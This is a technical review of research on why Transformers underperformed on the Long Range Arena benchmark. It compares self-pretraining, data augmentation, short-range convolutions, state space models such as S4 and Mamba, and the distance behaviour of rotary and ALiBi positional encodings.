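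Even without pretraining, the Transformer's average score is more than 20 points above its 2020 average. Part of the rise comes from size, because the Image model is four times as wide and twice as deep as before. But the ListOps and Text models kept their width and depth and still scored about 8 and 14 points more than in the rerun with the older encoding. Rotary encoding, perhaps along with better tuning, must account for those gains.

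The most surprising result is the 84.72% on Path-X from scratch, because every Transformer in 2020 had stayed at chance. According to an appendix, a Transformer trained from scratch, presumably in the original configuration, never exceeded 52% even on the Path-X training data.

However, the Path-X models did not use full attention. To save computation, Amos and colleagues split the 16,384 tokens into four blocks of 4,096 and let each token attend only to its own block and the adjacent ones. Each block covers 32 of the picture's 128 rows, so information from the bottom half has to pass through several layers to reach a token in the top quarter. This is a mild locality bias, so the Path-X scores don't quite show what attention can do without one.

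Amos and colleagues also tried Path-X-256, the same puzzle with 65,536 tokens. Full attention would need about 4.3 billion attention scores per head, and they found the task computationally infeasible for the Transformer. Self-pretraining raised S4's accuracy from 67.82% to 87.11%. Only S4 has a result at this length, so nobody knows whether a self-pretrained Transformer would match it.

Self-pretraining did not always close the gap on other data. On a set of spoken commands, each recorded as 16,000 sound samples, it raised the Transformer's accuracy from 86.93% to 91.49%, but S4 reached 96.08% without it. On colour photographs, the Transformer rose from 79.41% to 90.29%, close to S4's 91.13%. On three tasks with medical signals, where both models were already nearly perfect, self-pretraining made the Transformer slightly worse.

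### Computation, data and model size

Self-pretraining takes extra computation, and longer training on labels might have helped as much. To check this, Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of epochs (150 for Image, 30 for Text) and varied the share they spent on pretraining:

| Share of epochs for pretraining | Transformer, Image | Transformer, Text | S4, Image | S4, Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
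| None | 75.04 | 79.08 | 87.83 | 87.51 |
| 20% | 84.45 | 90.20 | 87.15 | 89.50 |
| 40% | 84.95 | 90.56 | 87.72 | 89.10 |
| 60% | 84.32 | 90.65 | 87.63 | 88.87 |

When a fifth of the budget was spent on pretraining, the Transformer gained 9 points on Image and 11 on Text, so extra computation doesn't explain the result, at least on these two tasks.

They also varied the amount of training data, from 0.5% of the examples to all of them, but only for S4. Self-pretraining improved S4 only slightly with the full data, but by as much as 30% in relative terms when examples were scarce. This fits the idea that pretraining makes up for missing data. The paper doesn't include a matching curve for the Transformer, which would have shown how many labelled examples the Transformer needs to catch up with S4.

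Model size also affected the comparison. With 100,000 parameters, self-pretraining did not make up for the Transformer's lack of S4's built-in structure. The self-pretrained Transformer scored 74.43% on Image, while an S4 trained from scratch scored 81.36%. With 10 million parameters, the self-pretrained Transformer was slightly ahead, at 86.54% against 85.73%. When both models were self-pretrained, S4 scored higher at every size.

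### What the models learn by filling in tokens

S4's standard initialization makes its kernels decay slowly, at rates that don't depend on the task. Amos and colleagues found that after self-pretraining, the decay rate varied between tasks and between layers. On Text, the kernels became more local than the standard ones. On Path-X, they had peaks that lined up with the width of the image, and so with pixels in the same column. A bias toward nearby tokens in the sequence would not capture the Path-X pattern.

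Pretraining could replace most of S4's careful design. A randomly initialized diagonal linear recurrent network, a much simpler relative of S4, averaged 55.00% on four of the tasks when trained from scratch and 80.47% after self-pretraining. S4 averaged 82.85% when trained from scratch.

For Transformers, Coser and colleagues traced the gains to the query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores. In models with a single layer, they copied only these matrices from a self-pretrained model and initialised everything else randomly. Accuracy on Image rose from 48.6% to 60.7%, as much as with all the pretrained weights. Copying everything except the query and key matrices gave only 50.2%. In models with several layers, they also had to copy the normalisation and embedding weights to get most of the benefit. Li, Tian and colleagues similarly report in *On the Surprising Effectiveness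 of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* that the attention patterns from pretraining are enough for image models to reach comparable performance, even if they learn all their other features from scratch.

The pretrained matrices made each token attend mainly to its neighbours. In a small artificial task, the pattern appeared even when Coser and colleagues set the token content to zero and left only the sinusoidal encodings. The model had learned to turn absolute positions into a preference for nearby tokens, much like the one ALiBi builds in.

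Training from scratch did not achieve this. In another experiment, Coser and colleagues froze all attention weights at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network. Accuracy stayed at 40% on ListOps, 65% on Text and 78% on Retrieval, and rose from 50.3% to 53.5% on Image. It fell only on Pathfinder, from 67.2% to chance. Random attention weights spread attention almost evenly over the sequence. On four of the five tasks, the usual from-scratch score is therefore little evidence of how well attention combines short and long ranges, because trained attention contributed no more than random attention did.

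### Why labels may fail to train attention

Coser and colleagues offer a partial mathematical explanation. If the classifier takes the average over all tokens, the vector it receives from a single attention layer is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{out}_i = \sum_j \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\right) v_j$$

so only the total weight that each token receives makes a difference. Suppose all weights start at $1/n$ and the model shifts slightly towards attending to neighbours. Each token then receives more weight from its neighbours and less from distant tokens, and away from the ends of the sequence the two changes cancel out. The average stays the same, so the labels provide no gradient in that direction.

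In masked prediction, the model recovers each hidden token separately. If neighbouring tokens tend to resemble each other, attending to them reduces the error immediately, so gradient updates push the model towards local attention.

If this is right, scale-blindness hurts performance because attention starts out treating all distances alike and labels may be a poor signal for changing that. But the proof assumes one layer whose scores don't depend on the tokens' content. In a real Transformer, a nonlinear feed-forward network transforms each token before the averaging, so labels can provide some gradient. The proof also doesn't cover the 2020 models, which used a special token instead of an average. Coser and colleagues present the weak signal from labels as one possible obstacle, not the full explanation.

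### The puzzle of ListOps

The benefit of predicting hidden digits in ListOps is harder to explain than that of predicting hidden letters or pixels, because the digits are random. If the expression reads "4, hidden, 2", nothing in the context reveals the missing digit, and the best possible guess is right one time in ten. Amos and colleagues point this out but don't explain why pretraining adds about 20 points anyway.

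The brackets are a likely reason. The 17-token example used earlier has three opening brackets and three closing ones. If one token is hidden and the model sees three opening brackets but only two closing ones, the hidden token must be a closing bracket. With more tokens hidden, the answer is less certain, but the model can still improve its guesses by tracking which lists are open and how long each one is so far. Grouping tokens into lists is also the hard part of evaluating the expression, as the TreeLSTM's success suggested.

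Two results are consistent with this view. Coser and colleagues found that ListOps accuracy rose from 40% to 48% after one epoch of pretraining and to 55% after ten, with almost no further gain after 200. Bracket structure is simple enough for a model to learn that quickly. Amos and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 70M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. On Image, it scored 15 points higher than the same model trained from scratch, but on ListOps it scored less than 2 points higher, so ListOps seems to require practice on ListOps expressions. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by hiding only digits or only brackets.

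Self-pretraining also doesn't teach the model to solve the task completely. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* breaks down the answers of a differently trained Transformer that scored about 63%, slightly more than the best self-pretrained one. That Transformer guessed at random when the outermost operation was a sum, and its gains over simple guessing came from maximum, minimum and median. S4 and MEGA have similar overall scores, so this limit isn't specific to attention.

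### A recipe without a separate pretraining stage

The same paper reaches similar scores in a single training stage. Miralles-González and his co-authors suspected that the Transformer overfits because the benchmark has too little data for so flexible a model. They therefore made the training data more varied, in a different way for each kind of task:

- For Image, they added altered copies of the photographs.
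- For Pathfinder, they trained on the benchmark's easy and intermediate drawings as well as the hard ones. This tripled the number of examples, so they cut the number of epochs to a third.
- For ListOps, they shuffled the arguments of each operation, which doesn't change the answer. The 17-token example alone has $6! \times 2! \times 5! = 172{,}800$ orderings.
- For Text and Retrieval, they hid 30% of the characters and trained the model to fill them in and to classify the text at the same time, adding the two losses together.

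Shuffling the arguments in ListOps also changes their distances from the operator. An inner list may come right after the operator in one copy and hundreds of tokens later in another, but the answer is the same. Training on both copies gives the model direct evidence that this distance doesn't matter.

With rotary encoding and this recipe, the Transformer averaged 85.69% over the five tasks without Path-X, compared with 84.86% for the self-pretrained Transformer, 84.03% for S4 and 86.25% for MEGA. The 86.21% in the earlier comparison includes Path-X, so it isn't comparable. The recipe did not improve MEGA's score, which was 85.15% with it, perhaps because the researchers did not reproduce MEGA's original training exactly.

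Varied data alone was not enough, as the tests with other positional encodings show:

| Task | Rotary, without the recipe | Learned, with the recipe | Sinusoidal, with the recipe | Rotary, with the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 43.90 | 41.30 | 47.55 | 62.90 |
| Text | 69.73 | 64.49 | 88.47 | 90.33 |
| Retrieval | 85.34 | 83.31 | 87.06 | 90.80 |
| Image | 58.84 | 67.87 | 85.52 | 88.15 |
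| Pathfinder | 67.09 | 90.48 | 92.81 | 96.28 |
| Average | 64.98 | 69.49 | 80.28 | 85.69 |

The recipe adds about 21 points to the score of a Transformer with rotary encoding. Replacing learned positions with rotary ones adds 16 points when the recipe is already in place. With learned positions, the score on Text is 64.49%, almost the same as in 2020, despite the extra task of filling in characters. Training explains much of the gap, but only when combined with a positional encoding that makes distances easy to use.

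The from-scratch scores also depend on the settings. Without the recipe, the rotary Transformer averages 64.98% here, while the one that Amos and colleagues trained from scratch averages 72.19% on the same five tasks. Tuning alone might therefore yield some of the 21 points.

### Kernels without built-in decay

Li and colleagues had found that decay with distance was crucial in their convolutions, and Zimerman and Wolf had treated it as a key to success on the benchmark. Miralles-González and his co-authors tested this with gMLP, a network that can learn an independent weight for every distance up to the full sequence length. Its kernels don't have to be smooth or shrink with distance.

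With the recipe, gMLP averaged 85.98% over five tasks, compared with 84.19% for S4 and 84.61% for S5, a later SSM. The recipe hardly changed S4's score and slightly lowered S5's. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* concludes that the design of SSMs makes them more data-efficient on these tasks, but not better at modeling long ranges.

This shows that built-in decay isn't necessary for a high score, although gMLP may well have learned kernels that decay. The claim about data efficiency is less well supported, because the paper gives no score for gMLP without the recipe. If gMLP scored equally well without it, restricting the kernels would not even save data.

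### Ability and data efficiency

Those who blame the architecture can reply that if a Transformer needs self-pretraining or augmented data to match S4, then S4 has something built in that the Transformer lacks. Zimerman and Wolf had already argued that Transformers overfit because they lack a suitable prior, and a remedy that works by making the data richer is consistent with that explanation. Miralles-González and his co-authors largely agree, attributing the low scores to a weak inductive bias combined with scarce data.

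The reply is right that S4 needs less data than the Transformer to reach a given accuracy. Self-pretraining raises S4's accuracy by less than a point and the rotary Transformer's by 12, so S4 evidently starts with much of what the Transformer has to learn. But with suitable training, Transformers with standard attention reach about the same accuracy as S4 on the benchmark as a whole. They lack a prior and so need more data, which is a smaller defect than being unable to combine short and long ranges. The missing prior should also matter less as data grow, as it did when Zeng and colleagues moved from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

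Tay and colleagues avoided data augmentation and pretraining in their benchmark, and they allow others to list new results alongside the original table only if the new models had no pretraining. A score under these rules therefore reflects both ability and data efficiency, but papers that cite 36.37% on ListOps as a limit of attention treat it as a measure of ability alone. Miralles-González and his co-authors recommend standard methods against overfitting for all models, so that researchers can measure ability and data efficiency separately.

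Coser and colleagues argue for a third factor, which is how easily a model learns from labels at all. Amos and colleagues had reported that most of their from-scratch models fitted the training data almost perfectly, so that pretraining must have improved generalisation. Coser and colleagues found that it improved the fit to the training data as well. They also pretrained each model on the other task's pictures:

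| Pretraining data | Image, training | Image, held-out | Pathfinder, training | Pathfinder, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 50 | 83 | 67 |
| The task's own | 96 | 72 | 97 | 85 |
| The other task's | 97 | 57 | 91 | 68 |

On this view, the higher training accuracies are a sign that learning from labels is an optimisation problem. The held-out scores suggest that optimisation is only part of the explanation. On Image, the model pretrained on Pathfinder drawings fitted the training data as well as the one pretrained on photographs but scored 15 points lower on new pictures. Most of the benefit for new examples came from pretraining on the right kind of data.

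Building in a preference for nearby tokens worked less well than pretraining, which suggests that the missing prior is not simply such a preference. Coser and colleagues added ALiBi to sinusoidal encodings and trained from scratch. Accuracy on Image rose from 50.1% to 58.8%, compared with 72.2% after self-pretraining. Accuracy on Pathfinder rose from 67.1% to 67.8%, compared with 85.1%. With ALiBi as the only positional encoding, Pathfinder accuracy fell to chance, and self-pretraining did not fix this. These are single runs, but the differences on Pathfinder are large. Tracing a line down a picture requires links between pixels 32 positions apart, and a penalty that grows steadily with distance in the sequence penalises the pixel directly below more than the 31 irrelevant pixels in between. ALiBi did help when combined with pretraining. The self-pretrained model with both encodings reached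 90.1% on Pathfinder, the best result in the comparison.

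## The view that the benchmark mostly rewards short-range patterns

The answer to a task with a long input need not depend on distant parts of that input. For example, one phrase is often enough to tell whether a film review is positive. Tay and colleagues required long inputs in the Long Range Arena because they wanted to assess how models capture long-range dependencies. The explanations so far, whether based on architecture or training, assume that a model needs these dependencies to do well on the benchmark.

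*On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* tests the assumption with networks that cannot relate distant tokens to each other.

### Networks that see a few characters at a time

The networks are stacks of ordinary convolutions, four layers deep for Text and Retrieval and six for the other tasks. In a layer with a kernel of width $K$, each position takes in $\lfloor K/2 \rfloor$ positions on either side. Every layer extends the reach by the same amount, so after $L$ layers it is

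$$\text{reach} = L \cdot \lfloor K/2 \rfloor$$

With a kernel of 5 and four layers this gives 8 characters each way, or a window of 17 characters, about three English words. With a kernel of 61 and six layers it gives 180 positions each way. The scores are in per cent:

| Kernel | Reach, 4 layers | Text | Retrieval | Reach, 6 layers | Image | Pathfinder | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
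| 5 | 8 | 88.96 | 90.32 | 12 | 46.63 | 51.80 | 45.24 |
| 7 | 12 | 90.61 | 90.48 | 18 | 49.05 | 51.42 | 49.26 |
| 11 | 20 | 90.56 | 90.41 | 30 | 64.47 | 51.56 | 50.59 |
| 21 | 40 | 90.26 | 89.71 | 60 | 70.25 | 52.01 | 52.28 |
| 31 | 60 | 89.33 | 89.46 | 90 | 79.84 | 51.20 | 52.93 |
| 61 | 120 | 85.41 | 89.04 | 180 | 83.62 | 72.28 | 52.73 |
| MEGA | all | 90.43 | 91.25 | all | 90.44 | 96.01 | 63.14 |

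On the Text task, a network that uses 12 characters of context on each side does as well as MEGA. Wider kernels make it do worse, probably because they make it more likely to overfit.

The vanilla Transformer can relate any two characters in a review, yet it has stayed near 65% on Text. Failure to combine short and long ranges can't explain this score, because a model can reach 90% without combining them. More likely, the Transformer fails to build words out of characters. Models that receive whole words score in the high 80s without pretraining, about the same as the smallest convolution. A preference for nearby tokens may well help on Text, then, by helping the model form words.

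Networks with a kernel size of 61 on every task average 76.6%, which is 22 points above the vanilla Transformer of 2020 and compares with 74.0% for Zimerman and Wolf's LaS attention. The lead may be partly due to training, since it is unclear whether these networks were trained with the paper's recipe against overfitting.

### What averaging adds

A reach of 8 characters doesn't mean that the network judges a review from a single snippet of 17. In every task, the last step before the classifier is to average the vectors of all positions. If $f_i$ is the vector that the convolutions compute around position $i$, and the classifier is a simple weighted sum with weights $w$, the result is

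$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot f_i$$

so each window casts a vote and the classifier counts the votes. A review of 1,296 characters has 1,296 overlapping windows. The network can weigh praise in the opening against complaints at the end, but it can't work out that the last sentence takes back the first.

Miralles-González and his co-authors describe the kernel as limiting the range of dependencies the network can model. That is true of interactions between tokens, but the averaging still collects evidence from the whole sequence. Retrieval probably works similarly. The average gives a rough profile of each paper's vocabulary, and papers that share technical terms are more likely to cite each other. Showing that a short excerpt contains the answer would require training a classifier on excerpts alone.

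However, this qualification does little to support the case against attention. Self-attention averages over all positions when all its scores are equal, so the long-range part of Text should be easy for a scale-blind model.

### What the small kernels leave unexplained

On Image, accuracy keeps rising with reach. A reach of 30 positions is just too short to include the pixel directly above or below, which is 32 positions away, but the network still scores 64.47%, against 42.44% for the vanilla Transformer. With a reach of 180, between five and six rows each way, it scores within seven points of MEGA.

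On Pathfinder, by contrast, accuracy stays near chance for every kernel size up to 31. A kernel of 61 reaches 72.28%, about the same as the vanilla Transformer and 24 points below MEGA. The paper reports this as 75% of MEGA's score, but random guessing would get 52% of MEGA's score. Measured from chance, the network gains 22 points and MEGA gains 46. Averaging helps little because a short stretch of dashes looks the same whether or not it belongs to the line that joins the two circles.

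The experiment also leaves out Path-X. Each row of a Path-X image is 128 pixels long, so a reach of 180 positions would cover less than a row and a half. The case for short-range patterns is therefore strong for Text and Retrieval, reasonable for Image and weak for Pathfinder, and nobody has made it for Path-X.

### ListOps and the outermost operator

On ListOps, the best small kernel scores 52.93%, ten points below MEGA. But the finding about how the answers are distributed matters more for Cirrincione's argument, which relies on the vanilla Transformer's score of 36.37%.

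Guessing 9 when the outermost operation is a maximum and 0 when it is a minimum beats chance. For a median the most common answer is 4, and only sums produce all ten digits about equally often. Miralles-González and his co-authors calculate that a program that guesses the most common answer for the outermost operation is right about 36% of the time. A program that always answers 0, or always 9, is right about 17% of the time.

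These two figures fall inside the two groups of scores in the 2020 results, 33% to 38% and 15% to 19%. The use of these shortcuts is the simplest explanation of why so many designs stop at 36% to 38%, and it fits Coser and colleagues' finding that a Transformer with frozen random attention still reaches 40%. The match doesn't prove that the Transformers used the shortcuts. Proving that would require breaking down their answers by operator, which the paper does only for a much better model. If the explanation is right, the vanilla Transformer hardly learned to evaluate the expressions, and we can't tell from its score which distances gave it trouble.

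The small convolutions must do something more, since even a kernel of 5 scores 45.24%. They can presumably recognise the first operator, because no token precedes it, and detect the digits that follow. If an expression opens with a maximum and a 9 comes a few tokens later in the same list, the answer is 9, however long the rest is. Whether the networks use this shortcut is untested, and the paper does not show how much of the rise to 63% comes from local patterns.

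Sums allow no such shortcut, because changing any one argument changes the answer. Even the paper's Transformer that scored about 63% only guessed at them. On the other operations, it seemed to have learned when to reject the most common answer for a higher or lower one.

### Scores before and after pretraining

If the benchmark measured a general ability to use long contexts, models with similar scores should do about equally well on other long texts. Xiong and colleagues checked this with the eight tuned variants whose ListOps scores were nearly identical. The variants averaged between 59.3% and 61.7% across the three text-based tasks.

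They then put each kind of attention into a much larger network, with the architecture of the language model RoBERTa-large, and pretrained it from scratch to fill in missing words. The training data was mostly long documents (books, stories, news and Wikipedia) in sequences of 4,096 tokens. All eight models received 100,000 updates and used roughly the same amount of memory. One later test was TriviaQA, where a model must find the answer to a question in a long document. Its score, F1, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

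| Attention | Benchmark's text tasks (%) | Perplexity after pretraining | TriviaQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping blocks | 61.4 | 3.39 | 72.9 |
| Long-Short | 61.7 | 3.36 | 71.4 |
| Sliding window | 61.6 | 3.47 | 70.7 |
| Sinkhorn (learned sorting of blocks) | 60.6 | 4.03 | 68.5 |
| Reformer's hashing | 60.3 | 3.63 | 67.5 |
| Linformer | 59.3 | 4.14 | 65.2 |
| Nyström approximation | 61.7 | 3.79 | 57.3 |
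| Performer | 61.0 | 5.58 | 31.9 |

The methods' scores differed by up to 2.4 points on the benchmark and up to 41 points on TriviaQA. The Nyström approximation tied for first on the benchmark but ranked seventh out of eight on TriviaQA. Performer beat Reformer's hashing on the benchmark but scored far below it on TriviaQA.

Global tokens, which exchange information with the whole document, may explain part of the TriviaQA gap. Xiong and colleagues made the words of the question global tokens for five of the variants. Linformer, Nyström and Performer had no global tokens, and they have the three lowest scores. In a separate test, a model with non-overlapping blocks scored 12 points lower without global tokens. But its perplexity barely changed (3.52 against 3.54), so global tokens don't explain the differences in perplexity. The comparison also omits full attention, so although it undermines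 the benchmark as a predictor, it doesn't show how the vanilla Transformer would have ranked.

Models that compute exact attention to nearby tokens took three of the top places, so Xiong and colleagues asked whether the realistic tasks also rewarded short-range patterns. When they enlarged the blocks in a model without overlap, its TriviaQA score rose from 68.9 with blocks of 64 tokens to 73.2 with 256, but only to 73.5 with 512. In a document retrieval task, a model that could use only the first 256 tokens of each document scored 85.4, against 85.0 for the model with overlapping blocks and a global token. The answer passages tend to come near the start of a Wikipedia page, so a task that uses natural documents evidently does not always test long-range dependencies either.

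### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

The benchmark's average score combines quite different skills, and when models score similarly, the choice of tasks decides which one ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed this with the 2020 results. Its warning carries some weight because Dehghani and Tay also led the work on the Long Range Arena.

BigBird has the best average score over five tasks but is not the best on any one of them. The Linear Transformer is best on Text, Reformer on ListOps and Performer on Pathfinder. The Sparse Transformer, which attends to a fixed pattern of positions, is best on Retrieval and Image. Dehghani and colleagues list the leaders for 26 combinations of tasks, and seven models come first at least once.

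The vanilla Transformer is one of the seven. Without Pathfinder, it overtakes BigBird:

$$\frac{36.37+64.27+57.46+42.44}{4} = 50.14 \qquad \frac{36.05+64.02+59.29+40.83}{4} = 50.05$$

A lead of 0.09 points is negligible, and so is BigBird's lead of 0.6 points on all five tasks. But S4 beats the vanilla Transformer on every task, so no selection of tasks would reverse its advantage. The selection does affect how large the advantage looks, and a benchmark with more tasks like Pathfinder and fewer like Text would measure something closer to long-range ability.

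### Mamba's results in language and on the benchmark

Mamba, a state space model that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, does well in language modelling. According to Cirrincione, it also "achieves strong results on the LRA benchmark", but he gives no figures. Yu and Erichson (2025), in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, report the opposite. They compare Mamba with S4D, a simplified S4, and with their own modification of Mamba, B2S6:

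| Test | S4D | Mamba | B2S6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps (%) | 60.47 | 38.02 | 63.85 |
| Text (%) | 86.18 | 82.98 | 88.32 |
| Retrieval (%) | 89.46 | 72.14 | 91.44 |
| Image (%) | 88.19 | 69.82 | 88.81 |
| Pathfinder (%) | 93.06 | 69.26 | 95.93 |
| Path-X (%) | 91.95 | 67.32 | 97.90 |
| Average (%) | 84.89 | 66.59 | 87.71 |
| Perplexity on web text and books | 25.67 | 21.08 | 20.98 |

Yu and Erichson cite *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024), a review that tests such models on the benchmark, as evidence of the same weakness. They give training settings for B2S6 but not for Mamba, and they note that Mamba's training on these tasks is so unstable that a single step can drop an accurate model to chance accuracy. Better tuning might therefore raise the 66.59%, but the current evidence contradicts Cirrincione's remark.

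Mamba differs from S4D mainly in how it discards earlier information. At each step, both models multiply their memory by $e^{\Delta A}$, where $A$ is negative and $\Delta$ is the step size. With $A = -1$, a step size of 0.001 preserves 99.9% of the memory, and a step size of 5 preserves 0.7%. S4D learns step sizes that stay the same for every token, while Mamba computes a new one from each token, so a single token can erase nearly all memory of what came before it. Yu and Erichson consider this useful in language, where a few words carry most of the meaning. They see no comparable reason for a pixel's brightness to erase the memory of the rest of a picture.

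This may not be the main reason for the low scores. Yu and Erichson repaired Mamba by dividing its channels into blocks, adding a term that doesn't depend on the input, replacing real parameters with complex ones and slowing the learning of the step sizes. On the Image task, one version scored 87.19%. Without the added term it scored 81.54%, and with real parameters instead of complex ones it scored 53.81%. Complex parameters let a kernel oscillate as well as decay, which might help it pick out pixels at regular intervals, such as those in the same column. If so, much of the gain comes from the layout of the pictures, which has no counterpart in ordinary text.

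S4D leads Mamba by 18 points on the benchmark but trails it clearly in language modelling. The language experiment was small, with models of about 250 million parameters and one pass through the data, but the three models' architectures differed only in the recurrent unit. Success on the benchmark therefore doesn't imply success in language, though a model can do well on both, as B2S6 does. These results don't show that Mamba handles distance better than S4D, because perplexity averages over all tokens, including many that nearby words are enough to predict.

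### What a valid test needs

A test of long-range ability should vary the distance between the relevant tokens and keep everything else the same. An experiment in *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) comes close. The prompt is a list of numbered lines, each with a value. For some queries the answer is within the last 32 tokens, and for others the model needs the full context. But the answer is a line's label in one group and its value in the other, so the groups differ in more than distance.

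Miralles-González and his co-authors recommend synthetic tasks such as Pathfinder, in which researchers can adjust how far a model has to look. They doubt that natural language is suitable for a cheap benchmark, because it is hard to write questions that can't be answered without distant text. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tries to combine control with realism by using artificial biographies. It requires the relevant facts to fit in with the text around them, since a model might otherwise find them because they look out of place. It reports that results on these biographies correlate highly with results on real-world tasks.

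For the question of scale, the most relevant design is a generator that Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force*, describe. It produces sequences whose dependencies follow two patterns known from human language. The information that one token carries about another falls as a power of the distance $d$ between them, and the information that one stretch of text carries about the next grows as a power of its length $\ell$:

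$$I_{\text{tokens}}(d) \propto d^{-a}, \qquad I_{\text{stretches}}(\ell) \propto \ell^{\,b}, \quad 0 < b < 1$$

The generator stacks layers of correlated random variables, so the sequences have dependencies at every scale, in known proportions. Researchers can set the amount of long-range information to stay constant, grow slowly or grow in proportion to sequence length. Prothmann and colleagues report that models that do well when it stays constant can do poorly when it grows in proportion to length, but they give no figures.

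A good test also has to rule out shortcuts. Researchers could publish the scores of a small convolution with averaging, and of any simple guessing rule, next to those of the models. In ListOps, the outermost operation could always be a sum, so that reading the operator doesn't help and every argument affects the answer. The inner lists would have to keep their other operations, because in an expression made up only of sums, the answer is the last digit of the total of all the digits, and the brackets make no difference.

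Testing Cirrincione's claim would require three versions of such a task, one with only short dependencies, one with only long ones, and one with both. If scale-blindness causes the poor performance, standard attention should fall furthest behind an equally well-trained multi-scale model on the version with both.

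## Does attention stay blind to distance once it has position information?

Cirrincione claims that standard self-attention has no structural prior over distance. This is true of unmasked attention without position information, but most language models have both a positional encoding and a causal mask, so the claim matters in practice only if it also holds with these.

### What the encodings supply

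Attention with ALiBi is not blind to distance. The penalty multiplies the unnormalised weight of a token at distance $d$ by $e^{-m_h d}$, where $m_h$ is the head's slope. This factor halves every 1.4 tokens in the head with a slope of 1/2 and every 177 tokens in the head with a slope of 1/256. The eight heads therefore start with eight different ranges. For a token 1,000 places back, the factor is 0.02 in the head with the gentlest slope and practically zero in the head with the steepest.

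A good match in content can offset the penalty only up to a point. Wu and colleagues prove that if the query and key matrices are bounded, every weight in a layer stays within a constant factor of $e^{-md}$. Over several layers, the preference for nearby tokens is less simple, because information can travel in several hops, and a long distance can be divided into hops in more ways than a short one. In their simplified network, which has one head per layer and no residual connections, a token's influence peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$ after $t+1$ layers. With a slope of $m = 1/2$ and twelve layers, the peak is about 17 tokens back.

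Rotary encoding has no penalty term. It rotates pairs of coordinates, and the $r$-th pair completes a full turn every

$$\lambda_r = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_r} = 2\pi \cdot 10000^{2r/d_k}$$

tokens. In a head with 256 entries, the size that Google's Gemma 7B uses, these wavelengths run from about 6 tokens to about 58,000. If a query and a key point the same way in one pair of coordinates, the pair's contribution to the score at distance $d$ is $\cos(d\,\theta_r)$ times its contribution at distance 0:

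| Turn per token (radians) | Wavelength (tokens) | Distance 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.86 | 0.56 | −0.95 |
| 0.01 | 628 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.0001 | 62,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The fast-rotating pairs of dimensions separate neighbouring positions, and the slow ones hardly change over thousands of tokens. A rotary Transformer therefore has information about distance at many scales. Researchers disagree about whether it is also biased toward nearby tokens.

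### The dispute over rotary decay

Su and colleagues, who introduced the encoding, argued that attention scores shrink as distance grows. If all pairs start out aligned, they turn at different speeds, fall out of step and partly cancel. For a distance $d$ they derived the bound

$$\lvert q^\top R_d\, k\rvert \;\le\; C \sum_{j=1}^{d_k/2} \left\lvert \sum_{l=1}^{j} e^{\mathrm{i}\, d\,\theta_l} \right\rvert$$

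where $C$ depends on the query and key, and the right-hand side tends to fall with distance.

Many later papers assume this decay. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) describes it as a strong inductive bias towards local context, and *Beyond Real* (2025) states that attention between any query and key decreases with distance on average. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) write that most positional encodings contain a human-designed prior that nearer words matter more.

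But an upper bound can fall while the score itself stays level or rises, and *ID-Align* (2025) points out that this bound is not tight. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give two counterexamples. In one, they take any query $q$ and any distance $r$ and choose the key $k = R_r\,q$, which is the query turned by $r$ steps. For a token $r$ places back, the encoding undoes the turn:

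$$q^\top R_{-r}\,k = q^\top R_{-r} R_r\, q = \lVert q \rVert^2$$

This is the highest score a key of that length can get, so a head can learn to favour tokens at any particular distance. In the other counterexample, queries and keys are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. Their average score is zero at every distance, because rotating a random direction produces another random direction. Barbero and colleagues explain that the original argument considers only vectors that start out aligned. Rotation can raise the score of vectors that start out misaligned.

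The same symmetry applies to a network before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that with random weights, each token gives all its predecessors the same expected attention weight, with or without rotary encoding. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, removing the encoding hardly changed how much each input position influenced the last token (rank correlation 0.99). In both cases, the first tokens and the last token itself had the most influence. Chowdhury attributes this pattern to the causal mask and to the residual connections, which carry each token's own vector past the attention step. Wu and colleagues, whose derivation left out residual connections, predicted a complete collapse onto the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that large models do not show this collapse, and their residual connections probably explain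 why.

Training removes the symmetry, because learned queries and keys are not independent. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, define an "intrinsic distance bias" as the score at a given distance, averaged over content. They prove that this bias favours nearby tokens over very distant ones if a certain weighted average of the query-key products is positive. In a trained 7-billion-parameter model, that weighted average was positive for all of the roughly 1,000 position pairs they sampled, up to 64,000 tokens apart. This result is a good answer to the counterexample with random vectors.

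However, the theorem covers much less than this suggests. It requires the nearby token to be less than $b^{1/4}/8$ places away and the distant one more than $b$ places away, where $b$ is the base of the encoding (10,000 in the classic version). With the base of 500,000 that Wang and colleagues used, it compares tokens two or three places away with tokens more than 500,000 places away. With a base of 10,000, no token is near enough for the theorem to apply. They also prove that at very long distances the bias swings between positive and negative values, so it does not decline steadily.

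Their experiments give some evidence on whether the bias does harm. They replaced rotary encoding with one that suppresses the average effect of distance, then trained both versions on 8,000-token texts and briefly on 32,000-token books. At 16,000 tokens the perplexities were nearly the same (11.83 for the new encoding and 11.79 for rotary), but at 32,000 tokens the new encoding's perplexity was lower (11.74 against 12.96). The new encoding also changes how scores depend on content, so the gain may not come from removing the bias.

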